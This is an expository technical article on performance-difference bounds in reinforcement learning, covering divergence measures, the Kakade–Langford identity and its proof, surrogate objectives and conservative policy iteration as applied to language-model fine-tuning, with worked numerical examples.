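# Performance-difference bounds: how far a fine-tuned policy can move from its reference policy

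## Policies, values and measures of drift

Fine-tuning means training an already capable model further so that it does better at some task or behaves more as its developers want. Much of language model fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and an optimizer makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. In this field the model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next action. A performance-difference bound limits how far apart the average scores of two policies can be, given some measure of how differently the policies behave.

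Such bounds address a practical problem. A developer has fine-tuned a model and estimated the gain using outputs from an earlier model, the *reference policy*, because new outputs are expensive to produce and score. The fine-tuned model reaches situations that the reference policy seldom or never reached, so the data there are thin. Judging whether the estimated gain is real requires a definition of the gain and a way to measure the distance between the two models.

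### Decision processes and values

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. At each step, the policy observes the state $s$ and picks an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. It then receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the process moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. Lambert (2025) uses a thermostat as an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simplified here to keep the numbers round. The room is either cold or comfortable, and it starts cold. Turning the heater on makes the room comfortable at the next step, and turning it off makes it cold. Each step in a comfortable room earns a reward of 1, and each step in a cold room earns 0. The reference policy, written $\mu$, turns the heater on with probability 1/2 at every step and off otherwise, whatever the temperature.

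The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one run, with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth 0.35 of a reward now. A run that is cold for one step, comfortable for two, and cold from then on has a return of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The performance of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its average return over all runs.

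The *state value* $V^\mu(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under $\mu$. For the coin-flipping thermostat it comes to 4.5 in a cold room and 5.5 in a comfortable one. The *action value* $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the expected return if the first action is $a$ and $\mu$ chooses every action after that; turning the heater on in a cold room has an action value of 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95. The *advantage* is the difference between the two,

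$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s),$$

and it measures how much better an action is than the reference policy's average behaviour in the same state. Heater on, in a cold room, has an advantage of 4.95 − 4.5 = 0.45. Heater off has −0.45. Under $\mu$'s own choices the advantages in any state average to zero, which makes sense, since a policy cannot be better than itself.

The last definition is the *occupancy measure*, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair of state and action:

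$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The coin-flipping thermostat spends 0.55 of its discounted time in a cold room and has the heater on for half of that, so the pair (cold, on) has an occupancy of 0.275. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes all the frequencies sum to 1. Performance is then the average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by $1-\gamma$. Here that is 0.45/0.1 = 4.5, which matches the state value of the cold room, where every run starts. Many authors leave the factor out. As MIT's *Recitation 8 Handout* (2022) shows, the frequencies then sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so using a formula from one paper in another can introduce an error of a factor of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The occupancy measure matters because the performance-difference identity, the exact formula for $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$, averages the reference policy's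 advantages over the state-action pairs that the *new* policy visits.

### Text generation as a decision process

Text generation fits this scheme with few changes. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all tokens so far (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the action as the next token. The next state is the old text with the new token added at the end, so the transitions are deterministic. The reward is zero at every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

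Given the prompt "Is 91 a prime number?", a reference policy might answer "No" with probability 0.6 and "Yes" with probability 0.4, then stop. The correct answer, "No" (91 is 7 × 13), earns a reward of 1, and "Yes" earns 0. The prompt therefore has a state value of 0.6, "No" has an advantage of 0.4, and "Yes" has an advantage of −0.6. The end token has an advantage of zero because the answer has already determined the reward.

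Without discounting, the factor $1-\gamma$ is zero and the normalized occupancy measure no longer exists. Han and Hu instead use expected visit counts, which sum to the expected length of the response (2 in the example, often thousands in practice). When a model calls a search engine or runs code, outside text enters the state and the transitions are no longer deterministic.

True advantages are seldom available for real models because computing them requires the value of every half-finished text. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common shortcut, which is to sample a group of responses to one prompt and subtract the group's mean reward from each response's reward. If three of four responses are correct, every token of a correct response gets +0.25 and every token of the wrong one gets −0.75, including tokens that had nothing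 to do with the mistake. A bound stated in terms of true advantages does not automatically hold for these estimates.

Lambert instead describes the same training as a one-step process in which the whole response is a single action. Both descriptions give the same expected reward but very different figures for drift, because the distance between two models' next-token distributions is usually far smaller than the distance between their distributions over complete responses. To interpret a claimed guarantee, a reader has to know whether it refers to next tokens or complete responses.

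### Three measures of drift

Three measures cover nearly all of the bounds in this literature. For a new distribution $\pi$ and a reference distribution $\mu$ over the same outcomes, they are total variation (TV), Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and chi-squared divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu) = \tfrac12 \sum_a |\pi(a)-\mu(a)|$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}$$

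$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \sum_a \mu(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\right)^2$$

Total variation (TV) is the easiest measure to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the TV between two models' response distributions is 0.1, the new model's probability of giving a harmful answer, or a correct one, is within 0.1 of the old model's. KL divergence, measured in nats, and chi-squared have no upper limit. Some papers define chi-squared with a factor of 1/2, which the formula above omits.

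Suppose the reference policy gives three tokens the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the new policy gives them (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The probability ratios are 1.2, 1 and 0.5. Then

- TV = ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1
- KL = 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.1 ln 0.5 = 0.109 + 0 − 0.069 = 0.040
- χ² = 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.020 + 0 + 0.050 = 0.070

With the two distributions swapped, TV stays at 0.1 but KL becomes 0.047, so a KL figure needs its direction stated.

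The *coverage coefficient* is the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference's, averaged under the new policy. Here it is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.07. It equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. An average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so KL is at most the logarithm of this coefficient, $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, which is 0.068 here.

The three measures can disagree badly about what counts as a large change. Qi and colleagues give the example of a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. If all other tokens count as a single second outcome, the comparison with the first pair looks like this:

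| | Shift among common tokens | Rise of one rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.0001, 0.9999 |
| New policy | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.01, 0.99 |
| TV | 0.100 | 0.0099 |
| KL (new from reference) | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| Chi-squared | 0.070 | 0.980 |
| Coverage coefficient | 1.07 | 1.98 |
| Pinsker's ceiling on TV | 0.142 | 0.135 |

The change to the rare token moves a tenth as much probability, gives about the same KL divergence, and gives a chi-squared divergence fourteen times as large. Which measure is appropriate depends on the reward. If the rare token leads to a very low or very high reward, chi-squared is the measure that reflects how much the change can matter.

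KL and chi-squared are infinite if the new policy gives any probability to a token that has zero probability under the reference policy, whereas TV stays finite. To avoid infinite KL, *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) defines KL only when every outcome that is possible under the first distribution is also possible under the second.

The last row of the table comes from Pinsker's inequality, which turns a limit on KL into a limit on TV:

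$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

Pinsker's inequality holds for KL in either direction. For the common tokens, its bound of 0.142 is reasonably close to the true TV of 0.1. For the rare token, the bound is about fourteen times too high. Once KL reaches 2 nats, the bound reaches 1, the largest value TV can take. A bound that rules out no possible outcome is called *vacuous*, and many formal guarantees turn out to be vacuous when one puts in real numbers.

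### From single tokens to whole responses

KL is popular for language models largely because it adds up over tokens. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum with one term per token. Averaging each term over the possible next tokens, with the text before it held fixed, gives the KL divergence at that point in the text. The result is the chain rule, which *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states for text in this form:

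$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\mu(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. The average on the right is over responses sampled from the new policy, so token-level divergences measured on the reference policy's old responses are not a substitute.

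The other two measures do not add up in this way. If each of 100 tokens undergoes the common-token shift from the table, independently of the text before it, KL grows to 4.0 nats, while the coverage coefficient multiplies to 1.07¹⁰⁰, or about 868. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the number of samples by this coefficient, so 10,000 responses from the reference policy would give a developer about as much information as 12 from the new one. Han and Hu warn that over long agent transcripts the probability ratios can span several orders of magnitude, and that a few samples then dominate the estimate.

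Published KL figures are usually averages over a set of prompts, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes. An average of 1 nat can come from almost no drift on 99 of 100 prompts and 100 nats on the other.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the setting in which most readers will have met a KL limit. As Lambert sets it out, people first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, assumes that each response has a score and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$; a lead of one point thus means a 73% chance of winning. A developer fits a *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs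 one number, by making the recorded choices as likely as possible under this formula. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero of the scale means nothing. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The score $\hat r$ is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what people really want, and its errors add a separate term to any guarantee.

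### Two policies called "reference"

People often use "reference policy" for both the model $\pi_0$ in this formula and the policy that generated the latest batch of training data. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) distinguishes the two. The starting model, which is normally frozen, serves as the fixed reference for the whole run. The *rollout policy*, which changes with every batch, generates the current batch and supplies the denominator of the probability ratios in the update.

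Limiting each update's distance from its rollout policy does little to limit the model's total distance from its starting policy. If an algorithm keeps every update within a TV of 0.001 of its rollout policy, the model can still be at a TV of 1 from where it started after 1,000 updates, because small steps in the same direction add up. The model can drift this far more easily when training has no KL penalty. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models, including those of Magistral and Skywork OR-1, dropped the penalty to let the policy explore further.

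Papers use the term "reference policy" inconsistently. An appendix to *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) uses it for both the rollout policy and the pre-trained model within a few lines. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes experiments that train models from scratch, with no starting model worth staying close to, and the KL penalty in those experiments is relative to the rollout policy. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. A KL figure from step 1,000 of such a run therefore measures drift only since step 800.

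Judging an estimate requires measuring distance from the policy that generated the data, and that policy can be hard to identify. Developers commonly generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and Han and Hu point out that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the model's parameters are identical. A developer who recomputes the old probabilities with the training software, instead of storing those used during generation, is therefore measuring drift from a policy that did not generate the text.

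## The exact difference in value between two policies

The performance-difference identity holds for any two policies, however far apart they are. If a new policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\mu$ start from the same distribution of states, then

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\big].$$

The average is of the reference policy's advantages, over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns this average into a discounted total. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 100, so a new policy whose actions have an average advantage of 0.1 has a value 10 higher than the reference policy's.

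Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the identity in the form that later papers cite, usually as the "performance difference lemma". *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits work by Howard from 1960. Kakade and Langford multiply every value by $1-\gamma$, so their equation looks the same as the one above, but its values and advantages are 100 times smaller at $\gamma = 0.99$.

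### The proof

The idea is to follow the new policy and add up the reference policy's advantages along the way. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the advantage at step $t$ is

$$A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t) \,\big|\, s_t, a_t\big].$$

Multiply by $\gamma^t$, average over runs of $\pi$, and add up the steps from 0 to $m$:

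$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[A^\mu(s_t,a_t)] = \sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_t] + \sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[V^\mu(s_{t+1})] - \sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[V^\mu(s_t)].$$

The last two sums contain the same terms, shifted by one step. Step 0 adds $\gamma V^\mu(s_1)$ and step 1 subtracts it, step 1 adds $\gamma^2 V^\mu(s_2)$ and step 2 subtracts it, and so on. Only the two ends survive:

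$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[A^\mu(s_t,a_t)] = \sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_t] - \mathbb{E}[V^\mu(s_0)] + \gamma^{m+1}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[V^\mu(s_{m+1})].$$

Many versions of the proof go straight to an infinite sum, but *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) keeps the term left over after finitely many steps, which shows why the identity needs bounded rewards and $\gamma < 1$. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that bound is 100, so after 1,000 steps the leftover term is at most $0.99^{1000} \times 100$, or about 0.004.

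As $m$ grows, the leftover term goes to zero and the sum of rewards becomes $J(\pi)$. The term $\mathbb{E}[V^\mu(s_0)]$ equals $J(\mu)$ because both policies start from the same states. The right-hand side is therefore the gap in value. On the left, the discounted number of visits to each state-action pair is $d^\pi(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, so grouping the terms by pair gives the identity.

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, explains the result by switching from $\mu$ to $\pi$ one step at a time. Following $\pi$ for one step and $\mu$ afterward changes the value by the average advantage of $\pi$'s action in the first state. Following $\pi$ for a second step adds the discounted average advantage in the second state, which $\pi$'s first action influenced. The sum of these changes over all steps is the full difference in value.

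### A change of 0.01 that costs a third of the value

In state A, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1 and returns to A, while "leave" gives 0 and leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. Every run starts in A, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The reference policy leaves with probability 0.01 at each step and the new policy with probability 0.02. This example has the same structure as a long task in which every step carries a small risk of an unrecoverable mistake.

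A policy that leaves with probability $p$ collects 1 and returns to A with probability $1-p$, so its value satisfies $V = (1-p)(1+\gamma V)$, which gives

$$V = \frac{1-p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

The discounted number of visits to A is $1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$.

| | Reference policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of leaving | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Value of A | 49.75 | 32.89 |
| Discounted visits to A | 50.25 | 33.56 |

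The gap is 32.89 − 49.75 = −16.86. To get it from the identity, start with the reference policy's advantages:

- Staying has an action value of 1 + 0.99 × 49.75 = 50.25, so its advantage is 0.5025.
- Leaving has an action value of 0, so its advantage is −49.75.

Under the new policy, the average advantage in A is 0.98 × 0.5025 − 0.02 × 49.75 = −0.5025. The dead state contributes nothing, since every action there has zero advantage. Multiplying −0.5025 by the new policy's 33.56 discounted visits to A gives −16.86, as it should. In the normalized notation, A has an occupancy of 0.3356 under the new policy, and multiplying by the factor of 100 converts this back to the visit count.

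A recursion in Sun's (2021) *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* provides a second check. The gap at any state is the average advantage there plus the discounted gap at the next state. If $G$ is the gap at A, then $G = -0.5025 + 0.99 \times 0.98 \times G$, so $G$ is again −16.86.

The two policies are close by any of the usual measures. In state A, their total variation (TV) is 0.01, the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference is 0.0039 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.0101. Yet the new policy's value is 34% lower. It adds only one departure per hundred steps, but each departure loses all later reward, and the same risk recurs at every step.

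The loss therefore depends heavily on how much weight the discount factor puts on later rewards. The same change in behaviour reduces the value by 9% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and by 48% at $\gamma = 0.999$. The direction of the change matters too. A policy that never leaves is also at a TV of 0.01 from the reference, but its value is 100, about twice the reference's. A guarantee that depends only on TV has to allow for both the loss and the gain.

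### Episodes of fixed length

Text generation normally has no discount, and Qi and colleagues point out that the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ then goes to infinity. For an episode of $T$ steps, the identity becomes a plain sum:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[A^\mu_t(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) proves this form by recursion. The telescoping proof also works, and it is slightly easier than before because no reward can follow the last step. The leftover value is therefore exactly zero, and the proof needs no limit.

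In the earlier example, a reference policy answered "No" to "Is 91 a prime number?" with probability 0.6. If a new policy raises that to 0.8, the sum has one non-zero term, 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.2, which is the gain in the probability of a correct answer.

The advantage carries a subscript $t$ because the same action in the same state can have a higher value early in an episode than late. In the stay-or-leave example with 100 steps and no discount, the reference policy has a value of 62.76 and the new policy 42.50. The new policy's average advantage in state A is −0.63 at the first step, when leaving gives up 99 further steps, and only −0.01 at the last. The gap of −20.26 is the sum of these averages over all steps, each weighted by the probability that the new policy is still in A at that step. Discounting therefore did not cause the large loss in the discounted version.

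*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a token's advantage as the change it makes to the expected final reward, assuming the rollout policy writes the rest of the response. If a half-finished solution has a 60% chance of ending correctly and the next token lowers this to 45%, that token has an advantage of −0.15. The paper's bounds for long responses start from the sum above.

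### Why greedy updates can make a policy worse

Kakade and Langford were working on a weakness in policy iteration, a standard method for improving a policy. The method computes the action values of the current policy and then makes a greedy update, switching in every state to the action with the highest value. With exact values, this update cannot make the policy worse. The best action in a state never has a negative advantage, so the average on the right-hand side of the identity cannot be negative, whichever states the new policy visits. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) state more generally in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that a new policy is at least as good as the old one if its average advantage is non-negative in every state.

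In large problems the values are estimates, and some of the chosen actions will be worse than the ones they replace. Kakade and Langford quote a known guarantee for this case. If the estimated state values are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere, a greedy update can lower the value of a state by no more than

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 198 times the error, so the guarantee is weak unless the estimates are very good in every state.

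An example in Kakade's thesis, adapted from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, shows that losses of this size can happen. In the starting state, one action gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing. The other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. (Kakade scales the rewards differently.) With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving on at once has a value of 100 and waiting one step first has a value of 99, so the two action values differ by only 1. If the estimate for waiting is too high and the estimate for moving on is too low, each by slightly more than 0.5, the greedy update chooses to wait. The new policy then stays in the starting state forever, and the value falls from 100 to 0.

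The identity gives the full loss of 100, because waiting has an advantage of −1 and the new policy's discounted visits to the starting state total 100. Weighting by the old policy's visits would predict a loss of only 1, because the old policy visited that state once.

Practical evidence for the problem is less clear. In *A Natural Policy Gradient*, Kakade (2002) reproduced a Tetris experiment in which greedy policy iteration improved greatly and then got much worse, and had no explanation for the collapse. Wagner, in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*, found evidence that the main cause was numerical instability, not the oscillation of policies under approximate values that researchers had often blamed. The constructed example is therefore a better reason to distrust greedy updates than the Tetris result.

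### What stands in the way of using the identity

To evaluate the right-hand side, a developer needs exact advantages and the new policy's occupancy measure. Neither is normally available.

Small errors in the advantages matter because the identity multiplies them by the number of visits. In the stay-or-leave example, an error of 0.1 in the average advantage in A shifts the estimated gap by 3.4. Some errors do cancel. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves a version of the identity for an arbitrary value function $\hat V$, which need not be the value of any policy:

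$$J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\hat V(s_0)] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose that a developer estimates the reference policy's value in A as 45 instead of 49.75. The right-hand side comes to −12.11, and adding 45 gives 32.89, the correct value of the new policy. The estimate of the *gap* is off by 4.75, which is exactly the error in the value of the starting state. Errors in all other states cancel in the same way as the terms of the telescoping sum. However, this requires true rewards and transitions, and an average over the states that the new policy visits. With data from the reference policy, the errors generally do not cancel.

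*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports that the group-mean estimates common in language-model training are also substantially biased on MATH, a set of competition problems. The analysis covers groups in which the responses do not all receive the same reward. In uniform groups every response has an advantage of zero, so the policy learns only from the mixed groups, whose means are not representative. If the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time, about 43% of groups of eight contain no correct response. The mean reward in the mixed groups is 0.176 on average, so correct answers to this hard problem look less exceptional than they are.

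The occupancy measure is the more basic obstacle. A developer can find out which states the new policy visits by running it, but those runs also give its average reward, so the identity is no longer needed. Running the policy also doesn't help an optimizer that has to compare many candidates before running any of them. Schulman and colleagues note that the exact formula is hard to optimize directly because the visited states depend on the policy in a complicated way.

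Swapping the two policies does not remove the difficulty. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* states the identity using one policy's states and the other's action values. A developer can therefore average over the reference policy's known states, but this requires the new policy's advantages, which can't be computed without the unknown value of that policy. In the stay-or-leave example, the new policy's advantages are 0.671 for staying and −32.89 for leaving. Their average under the reference policy's choices is 0.3356, and multiplying by 50.25 visits correctly gives 16.86, the amount by which the reference is better.

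Data from the reference policy may also contain no information about the states that a better policy would visit. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. In a chain of 50 states, a policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Until then it receives no reward and every estimated advantage is zero, even though a policy that heads straight for the goal would be far better. Kakade and Langford call the underlying problem a "measure mismatch", because small improvements depend on the advantages in the states that the current policy visits, while the difference in value from the best policy depends on the advantages in the states that the best policy visits.

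If the new policy stays close to the reference, the two should visit similar states, so the reference's states can replace the new policy's with limited error. In the stay-or-leave example, this substitution multiplies −0.5025 by 50.25 visits instead of 33.56, giving a predicted loss of 25.25, about 50% more than the true loss. Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, limits this error by moving only a small part of the way towards the greedy policy at each update.

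## Turning the identity into a bound computable from reference data

The *surrogate objective* takes the right-hand side of the performance-difference identity and averages over the reference policy's states instead of the new policy's, while keeping the new policy's action probabilities:

$$L_\mu(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu}\big[\bar A(s)\big], \qquad \bar A(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A^\mu(s,a).$$

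Here $d^\mu(s)$ is the occupancy of state $s$, summed over actions, and $\bar A(s)$ is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in that state. A developer can estimate $L_\mu(\pi)$ from reference data alone by weighting each recorded advantage by the ratio $\pi(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$. Some papers, including one by Schulman and colleagues, add $J(\mu)$ to the surrogate so that it estimates the new policy's value rather than its gain over the reference policy.

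Subtracting the surrogate from the identity gives its exact error:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) - L_\mu(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \big(d^\pi(s) - d^\mu(s)\big)\,\bar A(s).$$

In the stay-or-leave example, the new policy is twice as likely as the reference to leave the rewarding state A at each step. The occupancy of A is 0.5025 under the reference and 0.3356 under the new policy. The value of $\bar A$ is −0.5025 in A and zero in the dead state, so the error is 100 × (0.3356 − 0.5025) × (−0.5025) = 8.39. This equals the true change of −16.86 minus the surrogate's estimate of −25.25.

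Both factors in the sum shrink as the policies approach each other. Every bound in this section comes from bounding the two factors separately.

### Similar policies visit similar states

Schulman and colleagues use a coupling argument to limit the change in visited states. They consider running the two policies side by side from the same start, with the same random numbers. If the total variation (TV) distance between the policies is at most $\alpha$ in every state, the random numbers can be set up so that the policies pick the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at each step. Both runs are in the same state until the policies first disagree, so the probability that the runs have separated before step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this bound is 1% after one step and 63% after 100.

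A similar limit holds for the occupancies. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of starting states, and let $P_\pi$ turn a distribution over states into the distribution one step later under $\pi$. Then $d^\pi = (1-\gamma)\rho + \gamma P_\pi d^\pi$. Subtracting the same equation for $\mu$ gives

$$d^\pi - d^\mu = \gamma P_\pi (d^\pi - d^\mu) + \gamma (P_\pi - P_\mu)\, d^\mu.$$

Now take half the summed absolute values on both sides. A transition step cannot increase the distance between two distributions, so the first term on the right contributes at most $\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(d^\pi,d^\mu)$. The second contributes at most $\gamma \bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the TV between the two policies' actions, averaged over the reference policy's states. Solving for the distance gives

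$$\mathrm{TV}(d^\pi, d^\mu) \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D.$$

Achiam (2016) proved this inequality slightly differently in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 99, so an average TV of 0.01 could in principle change the visited states almost completely.

### First-order gain, second-order error

The average advantage shrinks too. Under the reference policy's own choices it is zero in every state, so

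$$\bar A(s) = \sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid s) - \mu(a \mid s)\big) A^\mu(s,a), \qquad |\bar A(s)| \le 2\,\mathrm{TV}(s)\,\max_a |A^\mu(s,a)|,$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(s)$ is the distance between the two policies' actions in state $s$.

The surrogate is an average of $\bar A(s)$, so it is proportional to the drift. Its error comes from multiplying $\bar A(s)$ by the change in visited states, so it is proportional to the drift squared. Schulman and colleagues explain the square using the coupled runs. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement between the policies, so only runs with at least two disagreements contribute to the error.

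Mixing the stay-or-leave reference with a policy that never leaves shows the effect. At each step the mixture follows the never-leave policy with probability $\alpha$ and the reference otherwise.

| $\alpha$ | Surrogate gain | True gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.25 | 50.25 | 25.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.525 | 2.657 | 0.132 |
| 0.01 | 0.2525 | 0.2538 | 0.0013 |

Cutting a small step tenfold, for example from 0.1 to 0.01, reduces the true gain about tenfold and the surrogate's error about a hundredfold. So if the surrogate gain is positive in some direction, a small enough step in that direction raises the true value. This requires exact advantages of the true reward, because errors in a learned reward do not shrink in the same way. The argument also does not determine how small the step must be, so the bounds are needed for that.

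### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford answered that question for mixtures. Let $\pi'$ be a target policy, such as the greedy one, and let $\pi = (1-\alpha)\mu + \alpha\pi'$. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L_\mu(\pi) - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon'\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}, \qquad \varepsilon' = \max_s \Big|\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s) A^\mu(s,a)\Big|.$$

The proof considers whether the mixture has followed the target before step $t$. With probability $(1-\alpha)^t$ it has not, and the state then has the same distribution as under the reference. Otherwise, the target's average advantage could be $-\varepsilon'$ where the surrogate used $+\varepsilon'$, and this gap of $2\varepsilon'$ gives the penalty its factor of 2. Since $1-\gamma(1-\alpha)$ is at least $1-\gamma$, the penalty is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon'\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, which gives a simpler but weaker bound.

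Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, works as follows:

1. A learner proposes a target policy whose average advantage over the current policy's states is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best possible.
2. Fresh runs measure that average advantage to within $\tau/3$.
3. If the measured figure is below $2\tau/3$, the algorithm stops.
4. Otherwise it subtracts $\tau/3$ from the figure as a safety margin, multiplies by $(1-\gamma)/4R$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, and uses the result as $\alpha$.

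With high probability every update improves the policy, and the algorithm stops after at most $72R^2/\tau^2$ proposals. For $R = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$ that is 7,200, however many states there are. (The tolerance is on the authors' scale, where values are multiplied by $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it corresponds to 10 on the scale used here.)

The policy may still be far from optimal when training stops, since the best policy may visit other states. Kakade and Langford therefore start runs from a wide spread of states, and their bound on the remaining gap includes the largest ratio between the best policy's state frequencies and those in the data. The guaranteed improvement applies to performance from these starting states, so performance from the original ones can still fall.

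### From mixtures to arbitrary policies

A neural network trained by gradient steps is not a mixture of its old self and a target. Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any pair of policies by replacing $\alpha$ with $D_{\max}$, the largest TV between them in any state:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L_\mu(\pi) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{\max}^2, \qquad A_{\max} = \max_{s,a}|A^\mu(s,a)|.$$

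Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replaced the maximum TV with the average:

$$\big|J(\pi) - J(\mu) - L_\mu(\pi)\big| \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar D, \qquad \varepsilon_\pi = \max_s|\bar A(s)|.$$

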